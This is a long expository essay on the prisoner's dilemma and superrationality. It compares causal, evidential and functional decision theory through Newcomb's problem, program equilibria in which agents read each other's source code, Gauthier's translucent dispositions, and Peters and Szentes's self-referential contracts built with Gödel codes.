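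Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's way of thinking. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and so expected six or seven of the others to cooperate. He then calculated that defecting would pay him more. Hofstadter points out that this calculation favours defection however many others are expected to cooperate. It also undermines Buresh's estimate, because if the others were like him, they would make the same calculation and none of them would cooperate.

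The experiment shows that clever people don't generally act on the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Hofstadter later wished he had told his friends explicitly that everyone was rational and should ignore moral feelings, so they may have lacked knowledge that the argument requires.

He got an even worse result from the readers of his column. He offered a prize of a million dollars divided by the total number of entries, and let each person claim any number of entries on one postcard. He estimated that 10,000 people had read the rules carefully. If each of them had rolled a die with 6,667 faces and entered once only when a particular face came up, the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 people wrote in. Of these, 1,133 claimed a single entry, but others competed to describe the largest number, and the prize shrank to practically nothing.

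### Which answer do they share?

The two schoolchildren agree because 507 divided by 13 is 39, whatever they think. If the girl reasoned that the boy will write whatever she writes, and she wanted the answer to be 49, it would still be 39. Two perfect reasoners will likewise agree about the prisoner's dilemma if it has a correct answer, but their agreement doesn't determine what that answer is. If the dominance argument is sound, both will find it and defect, and they will still have chosen alike. Symmetry rules out the outcomes in which the players choose differently, but it leaves both mutual cooperation and mutual defection possible.

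The last step of the argument selects mutual cooperation because the players prefer it, as if they could choose which answer is correct. Hofstadter sees this difficulty and calls the phrase "Take your pick" completely misleading, because the players are supposed to be working out an answer. He also accepts that the more convinced a player is of either answer, cooperating or defecting, the more confident that player should be that the others agree.

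In a postscript, he compares his faith in the argument to believing the sentence "This sentence is true", which one can consistently take to be either true or false. He suggests that existing logic may not settle whether to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation might then be added as an axiom, like the parallel postulate in geometry.

Superrationality seems best understood as the rule that you should do whatever would be best for you if everyone in your position did it. The rule is consistent, and players who all follow it in a prisoner's dilemma do better than players who all play their dominant strategies. But the argument for superrationality gives no reason to adopt the rule to someone who doesn't already accept it.

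### Acts that move together

Even if the two players are certain to choose alike, Row may not be justified in reasoning "if I cooperate, Column will cooperate, and if I defect, Column will defect". Bonanno points out in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that anyone who believes this should cooperate, if acting rationally means doing what is best given one's preferences and beliefs. Critics of cooperation must therefore object to the belief. Game theorists usually exclude it by requiring Row to hold the same beliefs about Column's action whichever action Row considers, on the grounds that the players choose independently and so neither can change what the other does.

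Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, objects that the decision to cooperate is unstable, because a prisoner who has concluded that both will stay silent can shorten her own sentence by confessing. Hofstadter would reply that the other prisoner reasons in the same way and would also switch. He imagines a pile of sealed envelopes containing other people's answers to the division problem. If you correct your own answer from 49 to 39, you also change your mind about what is in the envelopes, although the answers inside haven't changed. This is a good account of how one's beliefs should change, but it doesn't answer the objection that defecting gives a better outcome whatever the envelopes contain.

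In 1985 Richmond Campbell and Lanning Sowden collected the main papers in this debate in *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation*. In one of them, first published in 1979, David Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a form of Newcomb's problem. In the usual version of that problem, there are two boxes, an open one containing a thousand dollars and a closed one. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take that box alone, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The story of the caps has the same structure. Row's own cap, worth 1, corresponds to the thousand dollars, and Row can keep it or give it up. Column's cap, worth 2, corresponds to the million dollars, which Row may or may not receive. Column corresponds to the predictor, because Column is similar to Row and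 faces the same choice, so watching Column is a way of predicting what Row will do.

Lewis would take both boxes, no matter how reliable the predictor is. He also held that a prisoner should confess even if the two prisoners are certain to decide alike. Both conclusions follow from *causal decision theory*, the view that one should judge an act by what it causes, not by what it is evidence for.

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, draws the opposite conclusion to Lewis from the same comparison. He imagines sitting opposite a computer replica of himself that has copied every odd gesture he makes. Each has one button for confessing and one for not confessing. If both confess, he gets a thousand minutes of freedom, and if neither does, he gets a million. Confessing adds a thousand minutes whatever the replica does, but Leslie would not confess. He admits that his hand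 doesn't cause the replica's hand to move, but says that it *ensures* the movement, and calls this "quasi-causation".

Leslie also replaces the replica with an actor who tries to imitate him. The payoffs are the same, and confessing still looks better whatever the other player does, but nobody would follow the dominance argument here because the actor responds to Leslie's choice. So a player can't tell from the payoffs alone whether the dominance argument applies, and must also know how the two acts are connected, though the example doesn't show that similarity between the players is the right kind of connection.

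Leslie himself rejects a similar inference. He says that if a gene made people both smoke and develop a disease, deciding to smoke would be evidence that your identical twin will fall ill, but it wouldn't quasi-cause the illness. He allows quasi-causation between similar acts, but not between an act and the shared factors behind it. He asserts this boundary without really arguing for it. A causal decision theorist will say that your act is only evidence in both cases.

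Bonanno, more cautious than either side, thinks that Row's belief may be far-fetched but isn't necessarily irrational, because game theorists already accept similar beliefs about other people. In an example of Robert Aumann's, a third player thinks that two others will probably act alike because they went to the same business school, without knowing what it taught them. Wolfgang Spohn has developed an equilibrium concept in which players think of their own decisions as having a common cause, as in Aumann's example, and mutual cooperation can be such an equilibrium. But Aumann's third player is predicting what two other people will do, whereas Row is one of the two people acting and hasn't decided yet, so one can accept the third player's belief and still reject Row's.

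### How alike is alike enough?

Defenders of the argument say the players needn't be alike in everything. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* says that differences in height or taste in food don't matter if the players make this decision in the same way, and that being 99% sure that they do is enough.

Suppose Row does treat its own action as evidence about Column's. With the payoffs used so far, cooperating then has the higher expected payoff only if

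P(Column cooperates | Row cooperates) − P(Column cooperates | Row defects) > 1/2.

If a match is equally likely whichever action Row takes, cooperating gives Row the higher expected payoff only when the probability of a match is above 3/4. The same threshold applies to the accuracy of the follower's forecasts in Brams's version of the game. Collins calculates a threshold of about 71% for an example with prison sentences, but then rejects this kind of calculation on causal grounds.

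With Hofstadter's payoffs the threshold is 5/7, which is also about 71%. His twenty friends form 190 possible pairs, and only 106 of them (56%) made the same choice. Even a high rate of matching doesn't show that one player's choice is evidence of the other's. If 95% of people defect whatever anyone else does, two strangers will match about nine times out of ten, but a cooperator has no more reason than a defector to expect the other to cooperate.

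The threshold can be much lower when there is little to gain from defecting. Leslie notes that if confessing added one minute to a million minutes of freedom, a match probability of 0.5000005 would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that real twins cooperate more often than strangers in experiments, though nobody suggests that they do so because of this argument.

Reasoning alike is less useful in games where the players ought to do different things. In the battle of the sexes, the players match only if one insists on their own favourite and the other gives way. Superrational players do best by insisting with probability 1/2, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.75, whereas either of the game's two pure equilibria would give both at least 1. And if the players have different actions to choose from, it isn't clear what choosing alike would mean.

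### From common rationality to matching texts

Howard called the symmetry argument "clearly an unusual argument" and compared it to the philosopher A. J. Ayer's example of a Calvinist who abstains from sin in order to have been saved. He built a model with programs in place of people, without trying to settle the questions the argument raises about free will and backwards causation. The model doesn't assume that the programs are rational, or even that a rational choice exists.

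In this model MIRROR checks the other program's text, so neither player has to assume that the other reasons the same way. Row can hold Column's program fixed, as game theorists require, and still find that switching programs wouldn't raise its payoff. The proof of equilibrium therefore doesn't depend on whether a problem has only one rational answer, or on whether Row may treat Column's choice as changing with its own.

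Being identical isn't enough to keep two programs cooperating. Two copies of always-cooperate also cooperate, but either author would gain by switching to always-defect. Two copies of MIRROR keep cooperating because each responds if the other program is different. Hofstadter's friends couldn't do this, since each had to choose a letter without learning anything about the others' choices.

The symmetry argument, if it worked, would let strangers in separate cells cooperate knowing only that the other was rational. Howard's players can't cooperate unless their programs can inspect each other. His model also keeps mutual defection as an equilibrium, an outcome the symmetry argument was meant to rule out. Players who can't confer might hope that equally rational people would write the same program, but this is harder to believe than that they would choose the same one of two actions, because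 programs that do the same thing can be written in endless ways.

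## Does cooperation through source code need a non-causal decision theory?

A causal decision theorist can reject the symmetry argument and still cooperate in the program game, because the text that Row submits affects what Column's program does. Suppose Row thinks that Column has submitted the clique program with probability r, and always-defect otherwise. Row then expects

2r + 1·(1 − r) = 1 + r

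from the clique program and 1 from always-defect, so the clique program is better if there is any chance at all that Column has submitted it too. Row's act brings about the difference, and Row doesn't have to treat the act as evidence of anything. A program equilibrium, as Tennenholtz defined it, needs no more than this.

The opposing argument considers the moment when the programs run. By then both texts are fixed and they match, so Column's program will cooperate. An agent in the position of Row's program that could choose again would get 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. So one might say that the program game hasn't made cooperation rational, but has only replaced the question of why Row should cooperate with the question of why anyone should keep a commitment that has already had its effect.

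Cooperation through the clique program does not need a non-causal decision theory, because the program's three lines only carry out a choice that Row made beforehand. But an agent could also go on deliberating after others have read its code, and what it should do then depends on the decision theory.

### Three theories

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) briefly summarises each of the main theories. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best causal effect. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action with the best "news value", the one you would be most pleased to learn you had taken. *Functional decision theory* recommends choosing the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave. A decision function is the set of rules that takes an agent from its beliefs and goals to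 an action.

The difference also shows in what each theory averages. Let U be the payoff, a an action, o whatever the agent has observed, and π a rule for choosing actions. The three theories maximise

- causal: E[U | do(a), o]
- evidential: E[U | a, o]
- functional: E[U | do(π)]

The word "do" means that the agent imagines setting something from outside and changes only what follows from it. The evidential theory leaves out "do", so an action can also change the agent's estimate of things the action doesn't affect. The functional theory applies "do" to the rule, and the effects include what any other copy or accurate model of the agent does by the same rule. The functional theory also leaves out o, so the agent picks the rule that is best overall rather than best given what it has seen.

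In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory therefore recommends taking both boxes, while evidential and functional decision theory recommend taking only the closed one. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish the latter two with a version in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that you would leave the thousand behind on seeing the million. An evidential decision theorist who sees the million learns nothing more from the choice and so takes both boxes, while a functional decision theorist still takes only the million.

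### When the program game becomes Newcomb's problem

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, reduces the prisoner's dilemma to three conditions:

1. I can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now has any effect on whether I get it.
3. I get the million if and only if you don't take your thousand.

Newcomb's problem has the same first two conditions, but in the third a prediction of my choice replaces the other prisoner's choice. The prediction doesn't have to come before my choice, and nobody has to make it, as long as some process goes on from which one could predict what I will do. Lewis's main example is a replica of me facing the same choice, either a duplicate made atom by atom or "a pattern of bits in a computer". The other prisoner is also a replica of me, though perhaps a poor one. With Lewis's payoffs, a replica that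 predicts my choice correctly 50.05% of the time is good enough for evidential decision theory to recommend leaving the thousand.

In the program game, the second condition fails while the players are still choosing what to submit, because Row's text affects whether Column's program cooperates. The players therefore don't face Newcomb's problem at that stage. After the texts are submitted, the condition holds, and anyone who can still act faces Newcomb's problem, with Column's program as the predictor. Barasz and colleagues call the prisoner's dilemma with an exchange of source code analogous to Newcomb's problem. The analogy is right for an agent whose code the other side has already read, but not for a programmer who is still writing.

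José Luis Bermúdez disputes Lewis's claim that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. As Badici (2023) reports in *Prisoner’s Dilemma and Newcomb’s Problem*, Bermúdez argues that they are the same only if the prisoners know that they are reliable replicas, and that if they know this they no longer face a genuine prisoner's dilemma. Badici replies that Lewis never assumed much confidence in the replica, and that at 50.05% confidence all four outcomes are still very much possible.

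Howard Sobel objected that a prisoner might be nearly certain that both will confess, but for unrelated reasons, so that staying silent would give the prisoner no evidence about what the other will do. Badici accepts the example but denies that it counts against Lewis, because a replica has to reason as the prisoner does, not just be likely to make the same choice.

Brams linked Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma four years before Lewis, but a causal decision theorist would not accept his solution by mutual prediction. If Column has already made the forecast, Row can't change it and gains 1 by defecting, however accurate Column is.

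### Five cases

The table gives each theory's verdict for the prisoner's dilemma used so far. In (a) and (b), there is some chance that the other side uses the clique program. In (c) and (d), the other side's program has read the agent's code, predicts fairly reliably what the agent will do, and does the same.

| | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(a) Programmers submit code** | submit the clique program | submit the clique program | submit the clique program |
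| **(b) An agent can rewrite itself before inspection** | rewrites itself | rewrites itself | rewrites itself if the wording matters |
| **(c) An agent can rewrite itself only after inspection** | defects | cooperates, unless it knows the other's action | cooperates |
| **(d) An agent is its own program, and nobody submitted it** | defects | cooperates, unless it knows the other's action | cooperates |
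| **(e) Two copies can't read each other** | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

In (a), the evidential and functional theories give Row a further reason to submit the clique program if Row believes that Column thinks in the same way, since Column will then probably submit it too. Two players who followed either theory and were certain that they thought alike could even submit always-cooperate and expect 2 each. A causal decision theorist would not, because Row gets 3 by defecting against a fixed always-cooperate program. But if there is any chance that Column has submitted always-defect instead, the clique program is safer and gives up no payoff, so Row can choose it under all three theories.

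Causal and functional decision theory disagree about mutual defection. A causal decision theorist who is certain that Column has submitted always-defect gets 1 from either program, so has no reason to prefer the clique program. Two functional decision theorists who know that they reason alike won't both submit always-defect, because that would give them 1 each and the clique program would give them 2 each. A non-causal theory can therefore help the players choose between equilibria, though cooperation is an equilibrium without it.

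Much of the early discussion of functional decision theory took place on LessWrong, an online forum. Contributors there treated the program game as a model of agents with symmetric decision processes, and used the clique program. But their proof was the standard one, and a causal decision theorist can accept every step.

Case (b) is much the same, except that the agent is its own author. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a causal decision theorist who can bind herself to taking one box before the predictor makes its prediction. She "would leap at" the chance, because binding herself now makes it much more likely that the box will contain the million. For the same reason, a causal agent whose code others will read tomorrow should turn itself into the clique program today.

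Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theorists don't need to commit themselves in advance, since they can always act as they would have wanted to commit to acting. That is true if the other side predicts actions. But the clique program defects against a functional agent with a different text, however willing that agent is to cooperate, because it doesn't predict what the agent will do. So a functional agent that expects to meet a clique program has to rewrite itself like everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem unfair if it rewards agents for how they decide and not for what they are predicted to do. By that standard, the clique program is an unfair opponent, and a program that cooperates when it can prove that the other will cooperate is a fair one.

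### Dispositions that others can see

The philosopher David Gauthier had already asked why someone should keep a commitment after it has had its effect. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tried to show that it can be rational for self-interested people to act morally. He contrasted *straightforward maximisers*, who always choose the action that benefits them most, with *constrained maximisers*, who are disposed to cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return. He assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often, but not always, tell which kind they are.

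Which disposition pays better depends on how often people guess right. Suppose a fraction c of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, the constrained maximiser mistakenly cooperates with probability q. With the payoffs used so far, the two types expect

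1 + cp − q(1 − c) and 1 + 2cq,

so constrained maximisation pays better if p/q is above 1 + 1/c. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as they fall for a defector. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, for example, they average 1.35 and the straightforward maximisers 1.2. If they recognise each other every time and never make a mistake, the two types average 1 + c and 1, the same as the clique program and always-defect.

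All this shows that you benefit from having the disposition. Gauthier also held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, challenges this second claim. Suppose the players first show their dispositions, then the other player acts, and then you do. Before the other player acts, you benefit from being disposed to cooperate. Afterwards you benefit from being disposed to defect, so by Gauthier's own standard you should change your disposition and act on the new one. The other player can foresee this and won't cooperate. If you can't change your disposition, you will cooperate, but only because the disposition forces you to, so you are not acting rationally.

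A defender of Gauthier can say that people who reconsider at the last moment also have a disposition, which a good enough observer would notice, so they never get the chance to exploit anyone. This is a good reason not to be such a person, but Macintosh can accept it, because he doubts only that the final act is rational. He proposes that the players change what they want. Someone who has come to prefer cooperating with suitable partners over exploiting them cooperates willingly. The change is worthwhile by the old preferences as long as it happens while the other player can still respond, so a causal decision theorist could make it too.

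Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, argues that if a disposition binds the person who has it, standard game theory can represent adopting it as an earlier move, and Gauthier has changed the game without changing what it means to be rational. If the disposition doesn't bind, the person will choose again at the last moment and defect. Beckmann also doubts that people who freely choose a disposition can show it as sincerely as if they had never had a choice. People who chose their dispositions for gain would try to fake them.

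Tennenholtz can accept the first alternative, because his players adopt their dispositions by submitting programs, and submitting a program is a move in the game. Players also can't fake a disposition, as long as the code that the other program inspects is the code that runs.

In *Artificial Morality*, Peter Danielson turned Gauthier's two types of people into programs, and his "moral robots" did better in a tournament than amoral competitors. A constrained maximiser should cooperate if the other would cooperate in response and defect otherwise. This is hard to program because it isn't clear what a constrained maximiser does, if anything, when it meets its own copy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson found an approximation that cooperates with its copy and with always-cooperate, and defects against always-defect.

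He preferred a second rule, *reciprocal cooperation*, which cooperates only if the other player would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. His approximation of it also cooperates with its copy and with the constrained maximiser, but it defects against always-cooperate. With the payoffs used so far, that defection earns it 3, while the constrained maximiser gets 2 against the same opponent. This is a strange result for a theory of morality, since the more successful robot exploits an unconditional cooperator.

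Beckmann objects that programs like Howard's and Danielson's don't choose rationally, because they follow a rule instead of maximising. This is true but harmless in case (a), where the people who submit the programs do the maximising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise finds conditional strategies more convincing as an answer to how to design a good player than to how to play. This leaves open the case of agents that nobody designed for the game.

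### After the inspection

In case (c), another program read an agent's code on Sunday, and the agent first hears of the game on Monday. The other program has worked out what the agent will do, including any rewriting that the agent's code would lead to, and will take the same action in the game.

The causal agent can still rewrite itself but has no reason to. Rewriting on Monday can influence only programs that read its code afterwards, and the other program read it on Sunday. The agent therefore defects, the other program has very probably predicted this, and each side gets 1. For the same reason, a causal agent that does rewrite itself doesn't become a functional one, because it cooperates with programs that read its code after the change but still defects against those that read it before.

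If the prediction is right 90% of the time, the evidential agent expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. In a second version, the agent learns what the other program does before it acts, and the other program cooperates only if it predicts that the agent will cooperate even after learning this. If the evidential agent learned that the other program had cooperated, it would defect, because it would get 3 for certain instead of 2. The other program predicts this and usually defects. The functional agent cooperates in both versions, so the second is the one case in which it does better than both of the others.

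An obvious objection is that the functional agent knowingly gives up an extra payoff of 1, even though the other program has already cooperated and nothing can undo that. Its defender will reply that agents who would take the extra 1 are rarely offered it. Causal decision theorists answer, in an argument Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to James Joyce, that some situations reward irrational people, and that rational people can't be faulted for doing badly in them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what an agent will decide, not to how it decides, so any agent can earn the reward by predictably making the right decision.

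Both sides agree that agents who would cooperate end up with higher payoffs, and that an agent who has already received cooperation would do even better by defecting, so the higher payoff doesn't settle the question. They disagree about whether to evaluate a rule across all the situations it might lead to, or an act in the situation the agent is in.

In case (c), one could still tell the causal agent that it should have rewritten itself on Saturday. In case (d), the agent has always had its present code, nobody wrote that code with this game in mind, and the agent could never have submitted a different program. The verdicts are the same as in (c), but a defender of the causal theory can no longer explain the bad result as a missed opportunity. MacDermott and colleagues note that people rarely meet exact copies or near-perfect predictors of themselves, while AI systems have code or model weights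 that others can duplicate or inspect.

It does have one way out. If the other program makes its prediction by running the agent's code, the agent may not know whether it is in that test run or in the real game. In the real game, cooperating costs the agent 1. In the test run, it causes the other program to cooperate, which is worth 2. If the agent thinks it is in the test run with probability s, and cares about the real payoff either way, cooperating is worth

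2s − (1 − s) = 3s − 1

more than defecting. It should cooperate if s is above 1/3, entirely for the sake of the effects. But this depends on how the other program works. One that analyses the code without running it gives the agent no such doubt, and the causal agent defects again.

### Copies that cannot read each other

In case (e), two copies of one program face each other and know that they are copies, but neither can read the other or respond to any signal from it. The argument for superrationality addressed the same situation, with shared rationality in place of shared code. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version in which mutual cooperation pays a million dollars each, mutual defection pays a thousand each, and a defector gets an extra thousand whatever the other does. Two causal agents defect and get a thousand each, while two functional agents cooperate and get a million each. *Functional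 Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that the functional agent stops cooperating when the other doesn't share its decision function. In this respect it resembles the clique program, except that it has to be told whom it is facing.

The evidential agent also cooperates, because its own cooperation is evidence that its copy will cooperate. The usual objection to evidential reasoning is a case like Leslie's gene, in which a hidden condition makes people both want to smoke and fall ill. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth a thousand and escaping the illness a million, and the evidential agent doesn't smoke, although abstaining can't protect it. The functional agent smokes, because the illness doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning about whether to smoke. Evidential decision theorists can reply that an agent who already knows how much it wants to smoke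 learns nothing more from smoking. But Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential agent who reasons this way also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If Lewis is right that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are the same, that agent should also defect against a copy.

Choosing a rule instead of an act isn't enough to make an agent cooperate with its copy. MacDermott and colleagues show that a causal decision theorist who chose rules without regard to what she had seen would take one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. But she would still defect against a copy of herself, because her rule has no physical effect on the copy's rule. To cooperate, the functional agent must also assume that changing its rule changes its copy's rule.

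Whether it may assume this depends on what "if my rule were different" means. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two readings. On the physical reading, we imagine that something altered the shared code's result in this one machine, so the copy is unaffected. On the logical reading, the code gives a different result wherever it runs, and the copy changes too.

Beckmann rejects the second kind of reasoning for players who are alike only because both are rational. If we expect them to make the same choice because each will act rationally, we lose that reason once we imagine one of them acting irrationally. This is a good objection to superrationality, but it is much weaker against copies, which choose alike because they run the same code and would still do so if that code made an irrational choice.

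Functional decision theory has a different weakness here. The code is a fixed text that produces a fixed output on a given input. If that output is "defect", asking what would have happened if the same text had produced "cooperate" is like asking what would follow if 6,288 and 1,048 had a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a deliberating agent doesn't yet know its output and can compare the possibilities, much as someone can work out what would follow from each possible answer to an unfinished calculation. But they need a rule for deciding what else changes along with the output, and the code doesn't supply one. A player in the program game doesn't have this problem, because one can find out what would happen if Row submitted a different text by running that text on the computer.

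## Contracts that refer to one another

Tennenholtz's players rely on a computer to run their programs. People also make conditional commitments in price guarantees, treaties and tax laws, and rely on courts to enforce them. In 2012 the economists Peters and Szentes published a theory of such commitments, in which each party's contract can depend on the text of everyone else's.

### Prices, tariffs and taxes

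Economists call a shop's promise to match any lower price a *meet-the-competition clause*. It can keep prices high, because competitors gain little by cutting theirs. Szentes (2015), in *Contractible contracts in common agency problems*, cites a study of two supermarket chains in North Carolina, Winn-Dixie and Food Lion. After Winn-Dixie adopted such a clause, the chains' prices became coordinated and shoppers were worse off. Most studies find no such effect when shops promise to *beat* a competitor's price.

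Trade agreements such as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade apply a similar principle, requiring countries to match one another's tariff cuts. Peters and Szentes take their main example from US state income taxes. Pennsylvania doesn't tax commuters from states that exempt Pennsylvanians in return. The Pennsylvania Department of Revenue's *Personal Income Tax Guide* lists reciprocal agreements with six states, including Virginia, and Virginia's revenue agency, Virginia Tax, lists Pennsylvania in turn.

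A logical puzzle arises when two states pass separate laws and each makes its tax exemption depend on the other's law. It does not arise when they negotiate and sign an agreement. A North Dakota law, reproduced on the legal website Counsel Stack, exempts people from other states who work there for no more than twenty days, but generally only if their home state "provides a substantially similar exclusion" or has no income tax. The Tax Foundation (2025), a US think tank, advises states to adopt reciprocity agreements with their neighbours but to avoid "mutuality requirements" in their exemptions.

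Suppose two states both pass North Dakota's law. If each exempts the other's residents, both conditions hold, and if neither does, both fail. Such a question reached the Indiana Court of Appeals (1981), where a trustee claimed that a California statute counted as a "similar, reciprocal exemption" under Indiana's inheritance tax law.

### What "reciprocal" could mean

A reciprocal contract can depend on what the other party does. Suppose two shops each pay $6 for an item that customers will buy for up to $10. Shop A commits to charging $10 if shop B does, and $6 otherwise. If B sets its price afterwards, it does best to charge $10, because it can't make a profit at any other price.

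If both shops commit at the same time, B can't simply charge $10, because A would then do better to drop its clause and charge $9.99. B needs its own clause to deter A. But if B adopts the same clause as A, the contracts no longer determine the price, as with any two promises to match.

A mediator could settle such cases, and also those in which the promises contradict each other, but the contracts were supposed to make a mediator unnecessary. (The parties could also sign a single contract that required both to cooperate. Peters and Szentes study what they can do if each has to make a commitment alone, as a state does when it passes a law.)

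The tax problem looks easier because one state's law can refer to the other state's law instead of its actions. One might define a reciprocal law as a law that exempts residents of the other state if that state has a reciprocal law, and taxes them otherwise. The intention is clear, but the definition uses the term it is meant to define.

A modeller could add "the reciprocal law" to a list of permitted laws and declare that two states that choose it exempt each other's commuters. Peters and Szentes object that this amounts to assuming the desired result. The added law also covers only one agreement. For one state to exempt commuters fully and the other only partly, the list would need two more special laws, each defined in terms of the other.

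Spelling out the condition doesn't work either. Let exempting be cooperation and taxing be defection in the prisoner's dilemma used so far. A level-0 law always exempts. A level-1 law exempts only residents of states with the level-0 law, a level-2 law exempts only residents of states with the level-1 law, and so on. Two states exempt each other only if both have the level-0 law or one has the level-0 law and the other the level-1 law. In either case, a state could gain by taxing everyone, so neither pair is in equilibrium. The law that the states want would exempt any state that exempts any state that exempts any state, and so on without end, so it would be infinitely long and no legislature could pass it.

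### Filling in the blank

Peters and Szentes require every contract to be a finite text in a formal language that includes arithmetic. Each text has a number, its Gödel code, which other contracts can use to refer to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract is a function from the code of the other player's contract to an action. The function must be *definable*, meaning that some formula of arithmetic is true of an input and an output exactly when the function gives that output for that input.

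For example, number the two actions 0 and 1, and consider a contract that takes action 0 if the other contract's code is even and action 1 if it is odd. If a is the code and b is the action, this formula defines the contract:

(b = 0 or b = 1) and there is a whole number z such that 2z = a + b.

If a is 7, the formula is true for b = 1, because 7 + 1 is even, and false for every other b. This contract has no practical use, but it shows how a statement about numbers can serve as an instruction.

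A contract that cooperates with its own copy needs some way to refer to its own code. It can't simply contain that code, because under the usual ways of assigning codes, a text's code is larger than any number in the text. Peters and Szentes solve this with a text that has a blank in it, marked by the variable x. They write [c] for the code of a text c, and ⟨n⟩ for the text whose code is n. Let ⟨n⟩(k) be that text with the number k in place of x. The players then construct the contract as follows:

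1. Write a template: "Cooperate if the other contract's code is [⟨x⟩(x)]. Otherwise, defect." This isn't a contract yet, because x has no value.
2. Work out the template's code, and call it g.
3. Put g in place of x. The finished contract is: "Cooperate if the other contract's code is [⟨g⟩(g)]. Otherwise, defect."

Since g is the template's code, the text ⟨g⟩ is the template. Putting g in place of x in the template gives ⟨g⟩(g), which is the finished contract. So the code that makes this contract cooperate, [⟨g⟩(g)], is the contract's own code.

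Suppose the template's code is 5,000 and the finished contract's code is 80,000. The contract contains the number 5,000 but not 80,000. To follow the contract, a judge takes text number 5,000, writes 5,000 in its blank, and works out the code of the result. The judge gets 80,000 and compares it with the code of the other player's contract. The number 5,000 serves the same purpose as the quotation in Howard's program.

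If both players submit this contract, the codes match and both cooperate. Any other text has a different code and leads the other player to defect, so the two contracts are in equilibrium for the same reason as two clique programs.

The same method works when the players have different roles, and Szentes goes through a version with two firms. Suppose that state A is to exempt commuters fully and state B is to exempt them partly. Their templates have two blanks, x and y:

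- **State A:** exempt fully if B's code is [⟨y⟩(x, y)], and otherwise tax.
- **State B:** exempt partly if A's code is [⟨x⟩(x, y)], and otherwise tax.

Let g be the code of A's template and h the code of B's, and substitute g for x and h for y in both templates. A's condition now refers to the template with code h after both its blanks are filled in, which is B's finished law. B's condition refers to A's finished law in the same way, so each law identifies the other without containing its text.

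### Which outcomes contracts can support

The general model has two stages and allows any number of players. Each player first submits a contract, which may permit more than one action. After seeing all the contracts, the players simultaneously choose among the actions that their own contracts permit. In the main theorem, players do not randomise. Their choices must also be in equilibrium after every possible set of contracts, not just the ones they actually submit. Game theorists call this requirement *subgame perfection*.

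Since punishers can't randomise, the theorem uses the *pure minimax value*,

w_i = min over a_−i of [ max over a_i of u_i(a_i, a_−i) ],

where a_−i consists of one definite action for each player other than i. This is at least as high as the ordinary minimax value v_i, because the punishers have fewer options. The theorem states that contracts can support a combination of actions a* if and only if u_i(a*) ≥ w_i for every player i.

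To support such a combination, the players use templates with one blank for each player and fill them in as before. Player i's finished contract checks whether each of the others has submitted the expected text. If exactly one player j hasn't, the contract prescribes player i's action for holding j to w_j. Otherwise it prescribes a*_i, player i's part in the agreement. As in Tennenholtz's proof, a player j who deviates alone doesn't gain, because j gets at most w_j, whatever j's new contract permits, and w_j is no more than u_j(a*).

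Unlike Tennenholtz's program, these contracts don't punish anyone if two players deviate at once. In Cooper and colleagues' three-player game, players 2 and 3 could both submit contracts that always defect and get 8 each instead of 6, because player 1's contract would find two unexpected texts and keep cooperating.

The other half of the theorem is that no equilibrium gives a player less than w_i. Suppose that player i gets less than w_i in some equilibrium, and switches to a contract that permits every action, whatever the others submit. The others' contracts can depend on player i's, so they may now permit different actions. But each of the other players still takes one definite action, and player i's action in the second stage is a best reply to theirs. A best reply to any combination of definite actions gives player i at least w_i, so player i gains by switching, and the original contracts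 weren't in equilibrium.

Unlike a constant program, the free contract doesn't reveal what its author will do. Peters and Szentes don't need Kalai and colleagues' rule about neutral devices, because a single free contract leaves every action open. But they do have to assume that players can still choose an action after reading one another's contracts.

For two players, the theorem's condition is the same as Rubinstein's condition for an enforceable outcome, so it too allows nothing in matching pennies.

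In a 2009 draft, Peters and Szentes also let players randomise among the actions that their contracts permit. Both players in matching pennies can then permit themselves both sides and toss coins. But these contracts can't fix the probabilities. Suppose Row still wants to match, but Column gets 1 for showing heads and 0 for showing tails, whatever Row does. If Column's contract permits both sides, Column shows heads and Row wins by matching. If it permits only one side, Row can match that too. A program in Tennenholtz's language could toss a fair coin for Column and keep Row's expected payoff at 0.

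If players may also randomise over which contract to submit, they can run joint lotteries as Kalai and colleagues described. The draft's second theorem is that contracts can support any joint lottery with rational probabilities if and only if each player's expected payoff is at least the amount the others can hold them down to under these rules.

### Contracts that nobody can compute

Definable functions include many that no computer can calculate. To show what their formal language can express, Peters and Szentes use Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove. A law that taxed commuters only if the theorem was false would have had a definite meaning for all that time, but no court could have applied it. No general method can ever work out what some contracts require, such as one that requires cooperation if the other contract's text, read as a computer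 program, eventually stops.

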